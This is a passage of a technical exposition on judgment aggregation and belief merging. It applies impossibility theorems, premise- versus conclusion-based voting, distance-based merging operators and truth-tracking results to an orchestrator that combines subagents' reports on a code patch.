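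The orchestrator could infer r from p and q, but the answer on r would then depend on the votes on other claims, which breaks independence. Peter Gärdenfors considered the demand for complete results unnatural, but showed in 2006 that dropping it helps a claim-by-claim rule little if the results must still include everything they imply. Dietrich and List strengthened this finding by proving that the remaining rules are oligarchies, in which the merged result consists of exactly the answers that all members of a fixed group share. On closely connected agendas, this follows from independence, unanimity preservation and universal domain. On the patch agenda, it follows if the orchestrator also applies the same standard to every claim and its negation.

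The proof again takes overlaps of decisive groups until one last group, the oligarchy, remains. It can have more than one member because answers no longer have to be complete. If Reviewers 2 and 3 form the oligarchy, the orchestrator rejects the merge and leaves p and q open, whereas Nehring and Puppe's rule would answer "no" to both.

If all reviewers must count equally, the oligarchy must include the whole panel, so the orchestrator accepts only unanimous answers. The patch example has no unanimous answers. Unanimity is harder to reach on larger panels. If ten reviewers each independently recognise a true claim 90 per cent of the time, all ten accept it only 35 per cent of the time.

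### Letting claims affect one another

List considers dropping independence the most promising way to avoid the contradiction. The patch example supports this view because the project's rule makes r depend on p and q, so a method that settles r without the reviewers' answers on p and q ignores useful evidence. However, dropping independence may let a source change the merged answer on one claim by misreporting another.

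Under premise-based voting, the orchestrator takes majority votes on p and q and infers r from the results. Both premises pass, so it merges the patch and can give its reasons, even though only Reviewer 1 supported the merge. Under conclusion-based voting, it takes a vote only on r and refuses the merge by two votes to one. It then has no combined answer on p or q, so it can't tell the programmer what needs fixing. Adding the majority answers on p and q would bring back the contradiction. Which method is more often right is a separate question.

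Premise-based voting can even overrule a unanimous panel. If each of three reviewers thinks a patch fails a different one of three requirements, the majority finds every requirement met, and the orchestrator merges a patch that every reviewer would reject. This is hard to avoid because, as Philippe Mongin proved in 2008, on certain agendas any rule that keeps independence only for the basic claims and accepts every claim the panel unanimously accepts must still be a dictatorship.

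The orchestrator must also choose which claims to treat as premises. The premises must be logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is possible, and the result is complete only if they determine every other claim. For the patch, p and q are the natural choice because the project's rule defines r in terms of them. But List and Pettit point out that people can also reasonably reason from the conclusion back to the premises. A reviewer who is confident that a patch is bad may conclude that one of the favourable checks missed something.

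### How the order of claims can decide the result

Sequential priority rules extend premise-based voting to any order of claims. The orchestrator considers the claims one at a time. If the answers it has already accepted imply an answer to the next claim, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, it takes the majority answer. For the same three reports on the patch, the six possible orders give three different results.

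| Order of claims | Merged result (p, q, r) | Majority overruled on |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r or q, p, r | (1,1,1) | r |
| p, r, q or r, p, q | (1,0,0) | q |
| q, r, p or r, q, p | (0,1,0) | p |

The orchestrator always ends up contradicting the majority on the last claim it considers. If it begins with r and p, for example, it decides not to merge the patch and accepts that the patch fixes the bug. It must then conclude that the patch breaks something else, although two reviewers found that it doesn't. Each of the three possible results matches one reviewer's report, so the order of the claims determines which report the orchestrator adopts.

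*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that, if the majority gives an answer on every claim, deciding the claims in different orders leads to different results exactly when the majority answers are inconsistent. An orchestrator can therefore collect all the majority answers first and check them against the constraint. If they satisfy it, every order gives the same result. Switching from majority voting to another formula doesn't remove the problem, because no formula that counts all sources equally can guarantee complete results that never depend on the order.

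In one of List's examples, each of three government ministers supports a different two of three spending increases and opposes higher taxes. All agree that the three increases together would require higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a tax rise and later have to reject the last spending increase, even though a majority supports it. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three increases and then have to raise taxes, which they all oppose.

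A single agent can have the same problem without any votes. List also describes a person who finds each of these statements plausible when considering it alone: young people should be free to plan their lives after school, this freedom would make compulsory national service unjustifiable, national service reduces crime, and reducing crime would make it justifiable. The person accepts or rejects national service depending on whether they start with the statements about crime or those about freedom. An orchestrator that reads reports one at a time and makes each new conclusion fit the earlier ones follows a similar procedure, so its decision could depend on which subagent finished first.

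A fixed order is easier to defend when it reflects how the claims depend on one another. For instance, an orchestrator might settle what the tests found before considering recommendations based on those tests. It should choose the order before it sees the reports, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever of the three results they prefer.

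## How does distance-based merging reach a consistent result?

Distance-based merging compares complete sets of answers, whereas claim-by-claim majority settles each claim separately, so it can contradict itself. The orchestrator considers only results that satisfy the integrity constraint, measures how far each one is from the reports, and keeps the closest. It therefore can't accept both reasons for merging a patch and then refuse to merge it.

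### The framework and its postulates

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) review their framework for belief merging in *Logic Based Merging*. Each source has a belief base, a finite set of statements it accepts. In logic, a base's models are the complete sets of answers it allows, and the term is unrelated to language models. Reviewer 1's report on the patch has one model, (1,1,1). A report containing only "it fixes the bug" has four, one for each way of answering the other two questions. The constraint also has models, which for the patch are the four permitted results.

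A merging operator takes a profile and a constraint and selects some of the constraint's models. If it selects several, the merged result includes only the statements that are true in all of them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez expect a reasonable operator to satisfy nine postulates, numbered IC0 to IC8 (IC stands for "integrity constraint").

| What the postulates secure | Postulates | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
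| A usable result | IC0, IC1 | The result satisfies the constraint, and it is consistent whenever the constraint is |
| No needless losses | IC2 | If the reports and the constraint are consistent together, the result is all of them combined |
| Equal treatment | IC3, IC4 | Rewording a report or the constraint without changing its meaning has no effect. If two reports each satisfy the constraint, the result can't be compatible with only one of them |
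| Stability when panels join | IC5, IC6 | If the merged results of two panels overlap, merging the panels together gives exactly the overlap |
| Stability when the constraint tightens | IC7, IC8 | If some of the selected results also satisfy an added constraint, exactly those stay selected |

In the earlier debugging example, IC2 requires the orchestrator to conclude that the parser is at fault, because the three reports are consistent and jointly imply it. IC5 and IC6 help when an orchestrator merges reports team by team. If one team's merged result leaves the parser and the cache as suspects, and another's leaves the cache and the network, the joint result must be the cache. If the two results don't overlap, the orchestrator has to go back to the original reports.

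IC4 assumes that the sources are equally reliable, which is often false when one report comes from a test run and another from a subagent's guess. An orchestrator that fully trusts the test can add its outcome to the constraint, so that the merged result must be consistent with it.

Two further postulates distinguish two families of operators. Majority operators satisfy Maj, which requires a group's view to prevail if the orchestrator adds enough copies of that group's reports to the profile. Arbitration operators satisfy Arb, which favours middle positions. If one source finds result A more plausible than B, another finds A more plausible than C, and the two sources together rank B and C equally, Arb requires A to rank above both.

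Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proved that an operator satisfies IC0 to IC8 exactly when it uses a certain kind of ranking. For each profile, the operator ranks all complete sets of answers by plausibility and selects the most plausible ones that the constraint permits. The rankings must meet six conditions that match the postulates. Distances are a convenient way to produce such rankings.

### Computing the closest result

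The procedure has four steps:

1. List the results that satisfy the constraint.
2. Measure the distance from each of these results to each report. If a report has several models, use the nearest one.
3. Combine each result's distances into a single score.
4. Keep the result with the best score, or all of them if several tie.

The orchestrator has to choose a distance for the second step and a way of combining distances for the third. The Hamming distance counts the claims on which two sets of answers differ, so (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) are at distance 2. The drastic distance is 0 if two sets of answers are identical and 1 otherwise, so a report that is wrong on one claim counts the same as one that is wrong on all of them.

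The simplest way to combine distances is to add them up. The max rule uses only the largest distance, which comes from the report the result fits worst. Leximax refines the max rule by sorting each result's distances from largest to smallest and comparing the lists entry by entry. For example, the distances (2,2,2) and (5,1,0) both add up to 6, but leximax ranks the first higher because its largest distance is smaller.

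The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the sum of Hamming distances (the "sum rule") to the court case that the patch example is based on. The last column of this table counts Reviewer 1's report twice.

| Permitted result (p, q, r) | Distance to Reviewer 1 | Distance to Reviewer 2 | Distance to Reviewer 3 | Sum | Largest | Sum with Reviewer 1 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
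| (1,0,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The majority answers, (1,1,0), would score only 3, but the constraint excludes them. Three results tie at 4, and each matches one reviewer's report. If Reviewer 1's report counts double, (1,1,1) wins and the orchestrator merges the patch.

### How the sum rule extends majority voting

When every report is complete, the orchestrator can count the same disagreements by claim instead of by reviewer. The score of a result is then

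Σ (number of reports that disagree with the result on claim c), summed over all claims c.

The majority answer on each claim minimizes that claim's term in the sum, so the sum rule selects the majority answers if they satisfy the constraint. If they don't, it overturns the set of majorities with the smallest total margin whose reversal satisfies the constraint.

Suppose seven reviewers judge the patch. Three return (1,1,1), two return (1,0,0) and two return (0,1,0). Majorities of five to two accept p and q, and a majority of four to three rejects r. The result (1,1,1) overturns only the narrow majority on r and scores 8, while (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) each score 10. The orchestrator therefore merges the patch, although most reviewers voted against it.

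The sum rule can reach a consistent result despite the impossibility theorems because it gives up independence. Everaere and colleagues argue that independence is a poor requirement anyway, using an example that can be adapted to a service with five components, A to E. Six subagents judge whether each component works and whether at least one has failed. All six report a failure, but two blame A and the other four each blame a different one of B, C, D and E. For every component, a majority therefore says it works, which contradicts the unanimous report of a failure. The result under the sum rule is that A has failed, because the majority saying A works is the narrowest, at four to two.

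Suppose instead that four subagents report that everything works and two report that every component has failed. The vote on A is again four to two, but here the majority answers are consistent, and the sum rule accepts that A works. An orchestrator that satisfied independence would have to give the same answer about A in both cases, even though the six reports in the first case make a failure of A much more plausible.

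### Following the majority or finding a compromise

The sum and the max can give different results. Suppose two sources report that a bug affects both of two files, a third reports that it affects neither, and no constraint links the files.

| Result (file 1, file 2) | Distance to source 1 | Distance to source 2 | Distance to source 3 | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
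| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule gives the answer reported by the two sources that agree. The max rule gives the answer that the bug affects exactly one file, without specifying which, although no source reported this. Adding a hundred sources that report both files as affected wouldn't change the max rule's answer, because a single dissenting report would still determine the largest distance.

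Compromises like this make more sense for goals. In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, four co-owners of a block of flats discuss building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, and building any two will raise the rent. Two owners want all three. The third wants none of them and no rent increase, and the fourth wants the court and the car park with no rent increase. Under the sum rule, the owners build all three and the rent rises, which overrides the third owner on all four points. Under leximax, they build either the court or the car park and the rent stays the same, so no owner loses on more than two points.

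Dividing losses fairly among sources is a poor reason to believe a claim about a file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors majority operators for judgments because the aim is to reach the right decision rather than to spread dissatisfaction evenly. Even when choosing what to do, a compromise can be worse than either proposal. For example, if two doctors recommend different treatments, combining them may be unsafe.

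In the two-file case, the max rule's compromise also contradicts the one thing all three sources agree on. Each reports either that both files are affected or that neither is, so they agree that the files are in the same state. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a requirement that prevents this contradiction, the disjunction property. If at least one report is compatible with the constraint, the merged result may include only possibilities that at least one report allows. Equivalently, it must imply whatever every report implies.

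The sum rule doesn't guarantee this property either. Suppose the form for the five components had left out the question of whether anything had failed. The majority answers would then be consistent, and the sum rule would produce the result that all five components work, even though all six subagents had found a failure. The orchestrator can often prevent this by putting important shared conclusions on the agenda, so that rejecting them adds to the score.

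*Disjunctive Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) introduces two families of operators that do satisfy the property. Quota operators keep the results that are consistent with enough of the reports. The other family uses leximin, which sorts the distances from smallest to largest before comparing them, so an exact match with one report ranks above a near match with all of them. In the two-file example, leximin gives the same result as the sum rule, that both files are affected. For the five components, it gives the result that A has failed, whether or not the form includes the extra question.

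The plain max rule can also fail to keep a claim that nobody disputes. Suppose one source reports that both files are affected, another that neither is, and a third only that the error log is incomplete. The disagreement about the files already makes the largest distance at least 1, and denying that the log is incomplete does not increase it, so the merged result leaves open whether the log is incomplete. This violates IC6, which is why Konieczny and Pino Pérez call the max rule only a "quasi-merging" operator. Leximax keeps the undisputed claim because it also compares the remaining distances.

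### Ties and incomplete reports

Max, leximax and the drastic distance produce the same three-way tie on the patch as the sum rule, because any two of the reviewers' reports differ on exactly two claims. In belief merging, a tie is a legitimate result that represents uncertainty. The three tied results agree only that the patch fixes the bug or breaks nothing else, or both, so the merged result includes that claim and leaves p, q and r open.

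The orchestrator still has to merge the patch or refuse it. Everaere and colleagues point out that nothing in a tied profile justifies preferring one answer, so choosing one means favouring some source or claim. If refusal is the project's safe default, the orchestrator could merge a patch only if every tied result supports it. Reweighting the reports is riskier because even the smallest extra weight for Reviewer 1 selects (1,1,1), so the decision would depend on a difference in reliability too small to measure.

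Gathering more evidence is a better way to break the tie, even if the evidence doesn't settle every question. Suppose a fourth reviewer reruns only the failing test and reports that the patch fixes the bug. This report is at distance 0 from (1,1,1) and (1,0,0), so their total distances stay at 4. It is at distance 1 from (0,1,0), whose total rises to 5. The orchestrator can now accept p and has only q left to check. If a test then shows that the patch does break something else, the orchestrator can add "not q" to the constraint. Under IC7 and IC8, it doesn't have to merge the reports again, because (1,0,0) is the only selected result that satisfies the new constraint.

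Incomplete reports cause problems when they leave out the constraint itself. In an example from *Belief base rationalization for propositional merging* (Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis, 2018), Alice and Bob disagree about where Charles lives. Bob says that Charles lives in Rijsel and that Rijsel is another name for Lille (it is the Flemish name). Alice says only that Charles doesn't live in Lille. Under the constraint, the two names refer to the same city, so Charles lives in both or in neither.

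The sum rule selects Bob's answer, that Charles lives in the city. If Charles lives there, Alice's report is only one answer away, because its nearest model is an impossible situation in which Charles lives in Rijsel but not in Lille. If Charles doesn't live there, Bob's report is two answers away. Bob's answer has the smaller distance only because Bob mentioned that Lille and Rijsel are the same city, which everyone accepts. The same could happen with subagents that refer to one server by two names.

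The remedy is to remove from each report the models that break the constraint before measuring distances. Alice's report then also rules out Rijsel, and the two sides tie at 2. Schwind and colleagues recommend this when the constraint states facts about the world, but not for every merge. The fourth co-owner, for instance, wanted two new facilities at the present rent, which the constraint rules out. Removing the impossible models would empty that report and discard useful information about what the owner wants.

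### Counting linked disagreements twice

Reviewers 1 and 2 differ on two claims, q and r, but one difference follows from the other. Both accept that the patch fixes the bug, so if they differ on whether it breaks anything else, under the project's rule they must also differ on whether to merge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Duddy and Piggins (2012) that the Hamming distance counts such disagreements twice.

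They propose counting the smallest number of consistent changes that turn one set of answers into another. A single change can alter several answers, as long as no other permitted set lies between the sets before and after it. A set lies between two others if it includes every answer they share. On this measure, (1,1,1) is one step from (1,0,0), because changing q also changes r. But (1,0,0) is two steps from (0,1,0), since (0,0,0) lies between them.

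Adding up these distances breaks the tie on the patch. (1,1,1) has the lowest total, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) score 3 and (0,0,0) scores 4, so the orchestrator merges the patch. On this agenda, the new distance is the same as the Hamming distance on p and q alone, so it gives the same decision as premise-based voting. Someone who thinks the two votes out of three against merging should have some weight can reasonably object that the correction removes real evidence along with the double counting.

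Keeping the Hamming distance is risky too, because the orchestrator's choice of questions for the form can decide the result. Suppose the form asks about r twice, once as "merge it" and once as "ready to merge". The result that accepts all four claims now scores 6, while the two that match Reviewers 2 and 3 score 5, so the redundant question has turned a three-way tie into a refusal to merge. IC3 doesn't prevent this, since it covers rewording the reports but not adding a new basic claim. Duddy and Piggins's proposed distance isn't affected, because it counts a change to both answers about merging as one step.

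### Computational cost and the average-voter rule

Each extra yes-or-no claim can double the number of possible results, so an agenda of 30 unconnected claims has more than a billion. A program doesn't have to check every possible result if the majority answers are consistent, but no known method is fast in every case when the constraints are complicated. Endriss and Grandi (2014) call distance-based rules of this kind "computationally intractable" in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*.

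Small agendas cause no difficulty, and the orchestrator can often split a large one. An agenda of ten separate patches, each with three claims and four permitted results, has 4¹⁰ permitted results overall, or about a million. Because no constraint links one patch to another and the reviewers' reports are complete, the sum rule can handle each patch separately and compare only 40 results in total.

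For harder cases, Endriss and Grandi propose choosing only from the submitted reports. Under the average-voter rule, the orchestrator selects the report with the smallest total distance to all the others. With 20 reports, it needs to compare only 190 pairs, whatever the constraint. The result is consistent as long as the selected report is, and any conclusion that follows from every report also follows from the selected one. The result also comes from a single subagent, so the orchestrator can ask that subagent for the evidence behind the whole set of answers.

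The report selected by the average-voter rule may be further from the profile than the best result is. If all n reports are complete and permitted, its total Hamming distance is at most 2(n − 1)/n times the smallest possible total, which is always less than double. In the five-component example without the extra question, the sum rule concludes that everything works, with a total distance of 6. The average-voter rule selects one of the two reports that blame A, with a total distance of 8. Here the average-voter rule needs less computation and also gives the more sensible answer, since all six subagents had found a failure.

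The rule also keeps any mistakes in the report it selects. If the most representative subagent misread a file that all the others read correctly, the misreading becomes part of the merged result.

### Pooling the claims instead

An older approach doesn't measure distances. The orchestrator pools the statements from all the reports and looks for maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets that would become inconsistent if any other statement from the pool were added. It then accepts whatever follows from every one of these sets.

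Pooling discards the number of sources that support a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four experts assess vaccines A to D for people over 65. Two experts say that A and B are effective. The third says that D is effective but A is not. The fourth says that A is effective and that C is effective if B is. The pool has two maximal consistent subsets, which differ only on A, so pooling doesn't settle whether A is effective, even though three of the four experts say it is. Under the sum rule, the result is that all four vaccines are effective, with a total distance of only 1.

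For the patch, pooling gives no information beyond the project's rule. The pool contains both answers to each of the three questions, so each of the four permitted results corresponds to a maximal consistent subset. This includes (0,0,0), which nobody reported and which the sum rule excludes. Adding more copies of Reviewer 1's report would not change this.

Pooling is also sensitive to how a source divides its statements. If one subagent lists "the cache is stale" and "the parser is broken" separately and another denies that the parser is broken, both maximal subsets still contain the stale cache. If the first subagent instead writes "the cache is stale and the parser is broken" as a single statement, the orchestrator must keep or drop it whole, and the cache finding no longer follows from both subsets. An operator that satisfies IC3 would give the same result in both cases.

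Researchers have reduced the first problem by selecting among the maximal subsets, for example by keeping those compatible with the most reports. But Konieczny and Pino Pérez found that none of the pooling operators they reviewed satisfies all nine postulates.

One advantage of pooling is that it can use a report that contradicts itself. Ordinary distance-based merging can't, because an inconsistent report has no models to measure a distance from. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis designed the DA² family of operators, which combines the two approaches. The orchestrator measures the distance from a possible result to each statement in a report, combines these into a distance for the report, and then combines the reports' distances as before.

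### When merging and judgment aggregation disagree

An orchestrator can merge the subagents' full reports and then derive the answers it needs from the result, or it can have each subagent fill in a form and then aggregate the forms. Everaere and colleagues show that these two procedures can give incompatible results, even if the merging uses a standard distance-based operator and the aggregation follows the majority whenever the majority is consistent.

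Suppose that exactly one of four modules, A to D, caused a crash. Two subagents blame A, and the other three blame B, C and D respectively. If the orchestrator merges their full reports on the four modules, the sum rule selects A because its score of 6 is the lowest, while the others score 8 each. But if the subagents report only on A, B and C, majorities reject A by three to two and B and C by four to one each. These answers are consistent and imply that D caused the crash, although only one of the five subagents blamed D.

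The orchestrator might leave D off the form because the subagents' answers about A, B and C determine their answers about D. If it includes D, majorities reject all four modules, even though one of them caused the crash. The sum rule then has to overturn the narrowest majority, so it also selects A.

The two procedures match in general only if the agenda lists every complete set of answers as a separate item. Everaere and colleagues prove that each merging operator then corresponds to a judgment aggregation rule that allows ties, and each such rule to a merging operator. This agenda would have eight items for three yes-or-no claims and more than a million for twenty, so an orchestrator that uses a shorter agenda has to choose its questions carefully.

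## Which merging rule is most likely to be right?

Several of the rules described so far each give a consistent decision on the patch, but their decisions sometimes differ. In the epistemic view of merging, there is one true state of the world, meaning one complete set of correct answers, and each report is a noisy signal of it. An orchestrator can therefore choose the rule that recovers this state most often. Which rule that is depends on the kind of mistakes the sources make.

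### A jury theorem for merged reports

In Condorcet's theorem, each voter picks one of two answers. Subagents often leave several states open, and *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* extends the theorem to reports of this kind. Suppose a report allows the true state with probability a, and allows a particular wrong state s with probability b(s). The sources count as reliable if

a > b(s) for every wrong state s.

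The reports must also share the same probabilities and be independent of one another given the true state. The orchestrator counts how many reports allow each state. As the number of sources grows, the probability that the true state has the highest count approaches 1. By the law of large numbers, the share of reports that allow the true state approaches a, while the share that allow any wrong state s approaches b(s), which is smaller.

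As with plurality voting, *a* doesn't have to exceed one half. A subagent that always answers "it could be anything" never excludes the true state, but it fails the condition because it allows every wrong state just as often.

The gap between a and b(s) largely determines how many sources the orchestrator needs. In simulations with seven yes-or-no claims (128 possible states), sources allowed the true state 90 per cent of the time. When they allowed each wrong state 60 per cent of the time, 40 sources were enough to single out the true state in over 90 per cent of runs. The number needed rose to 230 at 80 per cent and to 800 at 85 per cent. Few orchestrators run that many subagents, so vague reports can fail to single out the true state even when they are rarely wrong.

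The paper turns the theorem into a test for merging rules, the truth-tracking postulate. A rule passes if its result narrows to exactly the true state as the number of reliable sources of this kind grows. The sum of drastic distances passes because it selects the states that the most reports allow. Leximin passes with any distance. The sum of Hamming distances (the sum rule) and leximax with the Hamming distance both fail.

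The sum rule can fail even when the correct report is the most common one. Suppose a bug affects neither of two files. Each subagent reports this correctly with probability 0.4, reports that only file 1 is affected with probability 0.3, and reports that both are affected with probability 0.3. In a large enough panel, the drastic rule will select the correct report because it is the most common. But about 60 per cent of the reports will list file 1 as affected, so the sum rule's result will be that the bug affects file 1 alone.

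This failure matters less if the sources are right more often than not about each claim, but they aren't for file 1. The postulate also requires the exact truth, while a nearly right result may be good enough for an orchestrator. In *Truth approximation, belief merging, and peer disagreement*, Cevolani (2014) studies when merging brings a group closer to the truth and concludes that some variety of opinion helps.

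### Matching the rule to the errors

An orchestrator has one profile to work with, not an endless supply of sources. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, therefore ask which state best explains the reports it has received. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A noise model specifies how probable each profile would be under each possible true state.
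2. The orchestrator looks up the probability of the profile it received under each state that the constraint permits.
3. It selects the state that makes the profile most probable, or all such states if several tie. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate.

A merging rule fits a noise model if it always selects the same states as this procedure. The sum rule fits sources that misread single claims. To see why, suppose that n sources each answer all m claims, and that each source gets each claim wrong with probability e, independently and less than half the time. A report that differs from the true state on d claims then has probability

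e^d · (1 − e)^(m − d).

Because the sources are independent, the probability of the whole profile is the product of these terms. If D is the sum of all the distances, the product is

(1 − e)^(nm) · (e / (1 − e))^D.

The first factor is the same for every state. In the second, e / (1 − e) is less than 1, so the product is largest when D is smallest. The state with the smallest total Hamming distance therefore best explains the reports.

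Everaere and colleagues say the same result holds for reports that leave claims open, but their proof scores each report only by its nearest state. A full calculation would also include the other states the report allows, so the case for the sum rule is stronger when reports are complete.

The sum of drastic distances fits sources that misjudge whole states. Such a source wrongly excludes the true state with some probability below one half, and wrongly allows each other state with the same probability, however close that state is to the truth. Closeness between states then carries no information, so the orchestrator can only count the reports that allow each state. A reviewer who checks each claim with a separate test resembles the first model, while one who tested the wrong branch of the code is closer to the second, since all the answers may be wrong together.

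When the noise was low, about 30 reports on ten claims (1,024 possible states) were enough for each rule to single out the true state over 90 per cent of the time. The simulations tested each rule only on the noise it fits, so they don't show how much accuracy an orchestrator loses by choosing the wrong rule.

Everaere and colleagues show that the sum and leximax, with any distance, each fit some noise model, so fitting one isn't enough reason to choose a rule. Choosing a rule also requires some knowledge of how the orchestrator's own sources go wrong.

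Their results also give a new reason to accept most of the merging postulates. Any rule that fits a noise model satisfies IC0, IC1, IC3, IC7 and IC8. If the sources are independent, it also satisfies IC5 and IC6, which govern how the results of two panels combine. Subagents that share errors are not independent, which undermines the argument for IC5 and IC6. It also undermines the derivation of the sum rule, which multiplies the reports' probabilities and so counts one shared mistake as several pieces of evidence.

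For the patch, the noise model gives another reason to leave r out of the distance, as Duddy and Piggins's measure in effect does, and so to use premise-based voting. A reviewer who judges p and q and then applies the project's rule can't make a separate mistake about r.

### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

Premise-based voting isn't always more likely than conclusion-based voting to reach the right verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two in *Democracy and Argument*, using voters who are equally accurate on both premises and whose errors are independent. If three such voters are each right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right about a given premise with probability 0.784.

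If the patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, premise voting reaches the right answer when the majority is right about both premises, which has probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. Under conclusion voting, each reviewer supports the merge with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and a majority does so with probability 0.485.

If exactly one premise is true, the orchestrator should refuse the merge. Premise voting gets this wrong only if the majority accepts both the true premise and the false one, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.83. A single reviewer wrongly supports the merge with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so conclusion voting is right with probability 0.89. The same formulas give the figures for a panel of eleven.

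| True state | Premise voting, 3 reviewers | Conclusion voting, 3 reviewers | Premise voting, 11 reviewers | Conclusion voting, 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% | 85% | 47% |
| Exactly one true | 83% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Neither true | 95% | 98% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Average over four equally likely states | 81% | 81% | 92% | 86% |

With three reviewers, the two methods are about equally accurate overall, but they differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. Premise voting wrongly merges 9.6 per cent of all patches and wrongly refuses another 9.6 per cent, while conclusion voting wrongly merges 6.3 per cent and wrongly refuses 12.9 per cent. In this case, conclusion voting would be better for a project where bad merges are a bigger concern than delays.

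Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting does better than premise voting when there are few voters, their accuracy is low and the conclusion is unlikely to be true. For example, if each premise is true 20 per cent of the time, three reviewers who judge each premise with 70 per cent accuracy reach the right verdict on 93 per cent of patches by conclusion voting and 90 per cent by premise voting. Part of this advantage comes from conclusion voting's tendency to refuse patches, since an orchestrator that refused every patch without reading any reports would be right 96 per cent of the time.

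That tendency becomes a serious problem in large panels. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, treat the two methods as extremes of one family of distance-based rules, in which a disagreement about the conclusion counts w times as much as a disagreement about a premise. Premise voting has w = 0, the sum rule has w = 1, and conclusion voting is the limit as w grows. If both premises are true, the share of a large panel that accepts each premise approaches a, the accuracy of a single source, and the share that accepts the conclusion approaches a². The rule then accepts the conclusion if

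(2a − 1) + w(2a² − 1) > 0.

Premise voting therefore needs an accuracy above 0.5, the sum rule above about 0.618 and conclusion voting above about 0.707. Sources that are right 70 per cent of the time fall just short of the last threshold, so under conclusion voting an orchestrator becomes more likely to refuse a good patch as it adds more of them. If the conclusion is false, all three rules approach the right verdict as long as accuracy is above 0.5.

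Pigozzi and Hartmann (2006), in *Merging Judgments and the Problem of Truth-Tracking*, suggested that the sum rule might combine the strengths of both methods, because it did especially well at middling accuracy. The later study with Sprenger supports giving the conclusion little or no weight, except in small panels whose members are barely better than chance. In a test with eleven sources and an accuracy of 70 per cent, this held even when the penalty for a wrong acceptance equalled the reward for a right decision. With the three reviewers and four equally likely states above, the same scoring favours conclusion voting, by 0.75 to 0.71.

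### The right verdict for the right reasons

An orchestrator can correctly reject a patch for the wrong reason. Suppose a patch fixes the bug but breaks something else, and the orchestrator concludes from the merged reports that the patch breaks nothing but doesn't fix the bug. It is right to reject the patch, but the programmer will spend time trying to fix the bug again instead of repairing what the patch broke.

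If we count only correct verdicts reached for correct reasons, premise voting has an accuracy of 0.784² ≈ 61 per cent in all four states. About 19 points of its 81 per cent come from cases where the majority was wrong about at least one premise but the verdict was still right. For conclusion voting, Bovens and Rabinowicz count the cases where a majority of voters each judged both premises correctly, which gives 49 per cent. Premise voting can't do worse than conclusion voting on this standard, because whenever most voters are right about both premises, a majority is right about each premise.

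Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, prove the stronger result that if sources are right about each premise more than half the time, premise voting identifies the whole state more often than any other unbiased rule, however many sources there are. A rule is unbiased if it treats a claim and its negation alike, so that reversing every source's answer on a premise reverses the merged answer.

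The proof can assume that all states are equally likely, because an unbiased rule is equally accurate whichever state is true, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how common each state is. The best guess is then the state that the reports make most probable. If the sources are equally accurate and their errors are independent, taking the majority answer on each premise gives that state.

The theorem leaves out rules that use background knowledge. An orchestrator that knows most patches break something could use that knowledge, and would then no longer be unbiased. It might not gain much, though. Hartmann and colleagues compared premise voting with an ideal decision-maker who knew both the sources' accuracy and how often the premises were true, and found little difference in their verdicts for typical values. The theorem also assumes that every source judges every premise, but many subagents'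 reports don't cover them all. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* points out that earlier comparisons of these methods have the same restriction.

The most probable state may not give the most probable verdict. In the original patch example, p and q each have a two-to-one majority. If the reviewers are 70 per cent accurate and the four states were equally likely beforehand, each premise is true with probability 0.7 after the reports. The state (1,1,1) is the most probable, at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but the other three states all lead to a refusal, and their probabilities add up to 0.51. An orchestrator that has to explain its decision has reason to report (1,1,1), but if only the correctness of the verdict matters, it should refuse the merge, though by a narrow margin.

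### Merging evidence instead of verdicts

All these rules combine the sources' answers and ignore the evidence behind them. In *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence* (2015), the philosopher Jon Williamson argues that a group should first pool its members' evidence, then work out how strongly that evidence supports a claim, and accept the claim if doing so has the higher expected utility.

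One of the paper's examples of the last step can be applied to the patch. Merging a good patch is worth 5 and merging a bad one −4, while refusing a good patch is worth −1 and refusing a bad one 3. If P is the probability that the patch is good, the orchestrator should merge it when

5P − 4(1 − P) > −P + 3(1 − P),

or when P is greater than 7/13, about 54 per cent. The 49 per cent calculated above would not be enough.

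Williamson gives three reasons for starting with evidence. First, verdicts can be partly arbitrary, as when every member of a group expects a football team to win only out of optimism. Merging their verdicts would commit the group to expecting a win, whereas merging their evidence would show that they have none for it. Second, verdicts don't show how much evidence lies behind them. Suppose Reviewer 2 rejects q because a regression test failed, while the other two accept q after reading the code without running it. A majority accepts q, even though the failed test is much better evidence than the two readings. Third, aggregating judgments directly is subject to the impossibility theorems.

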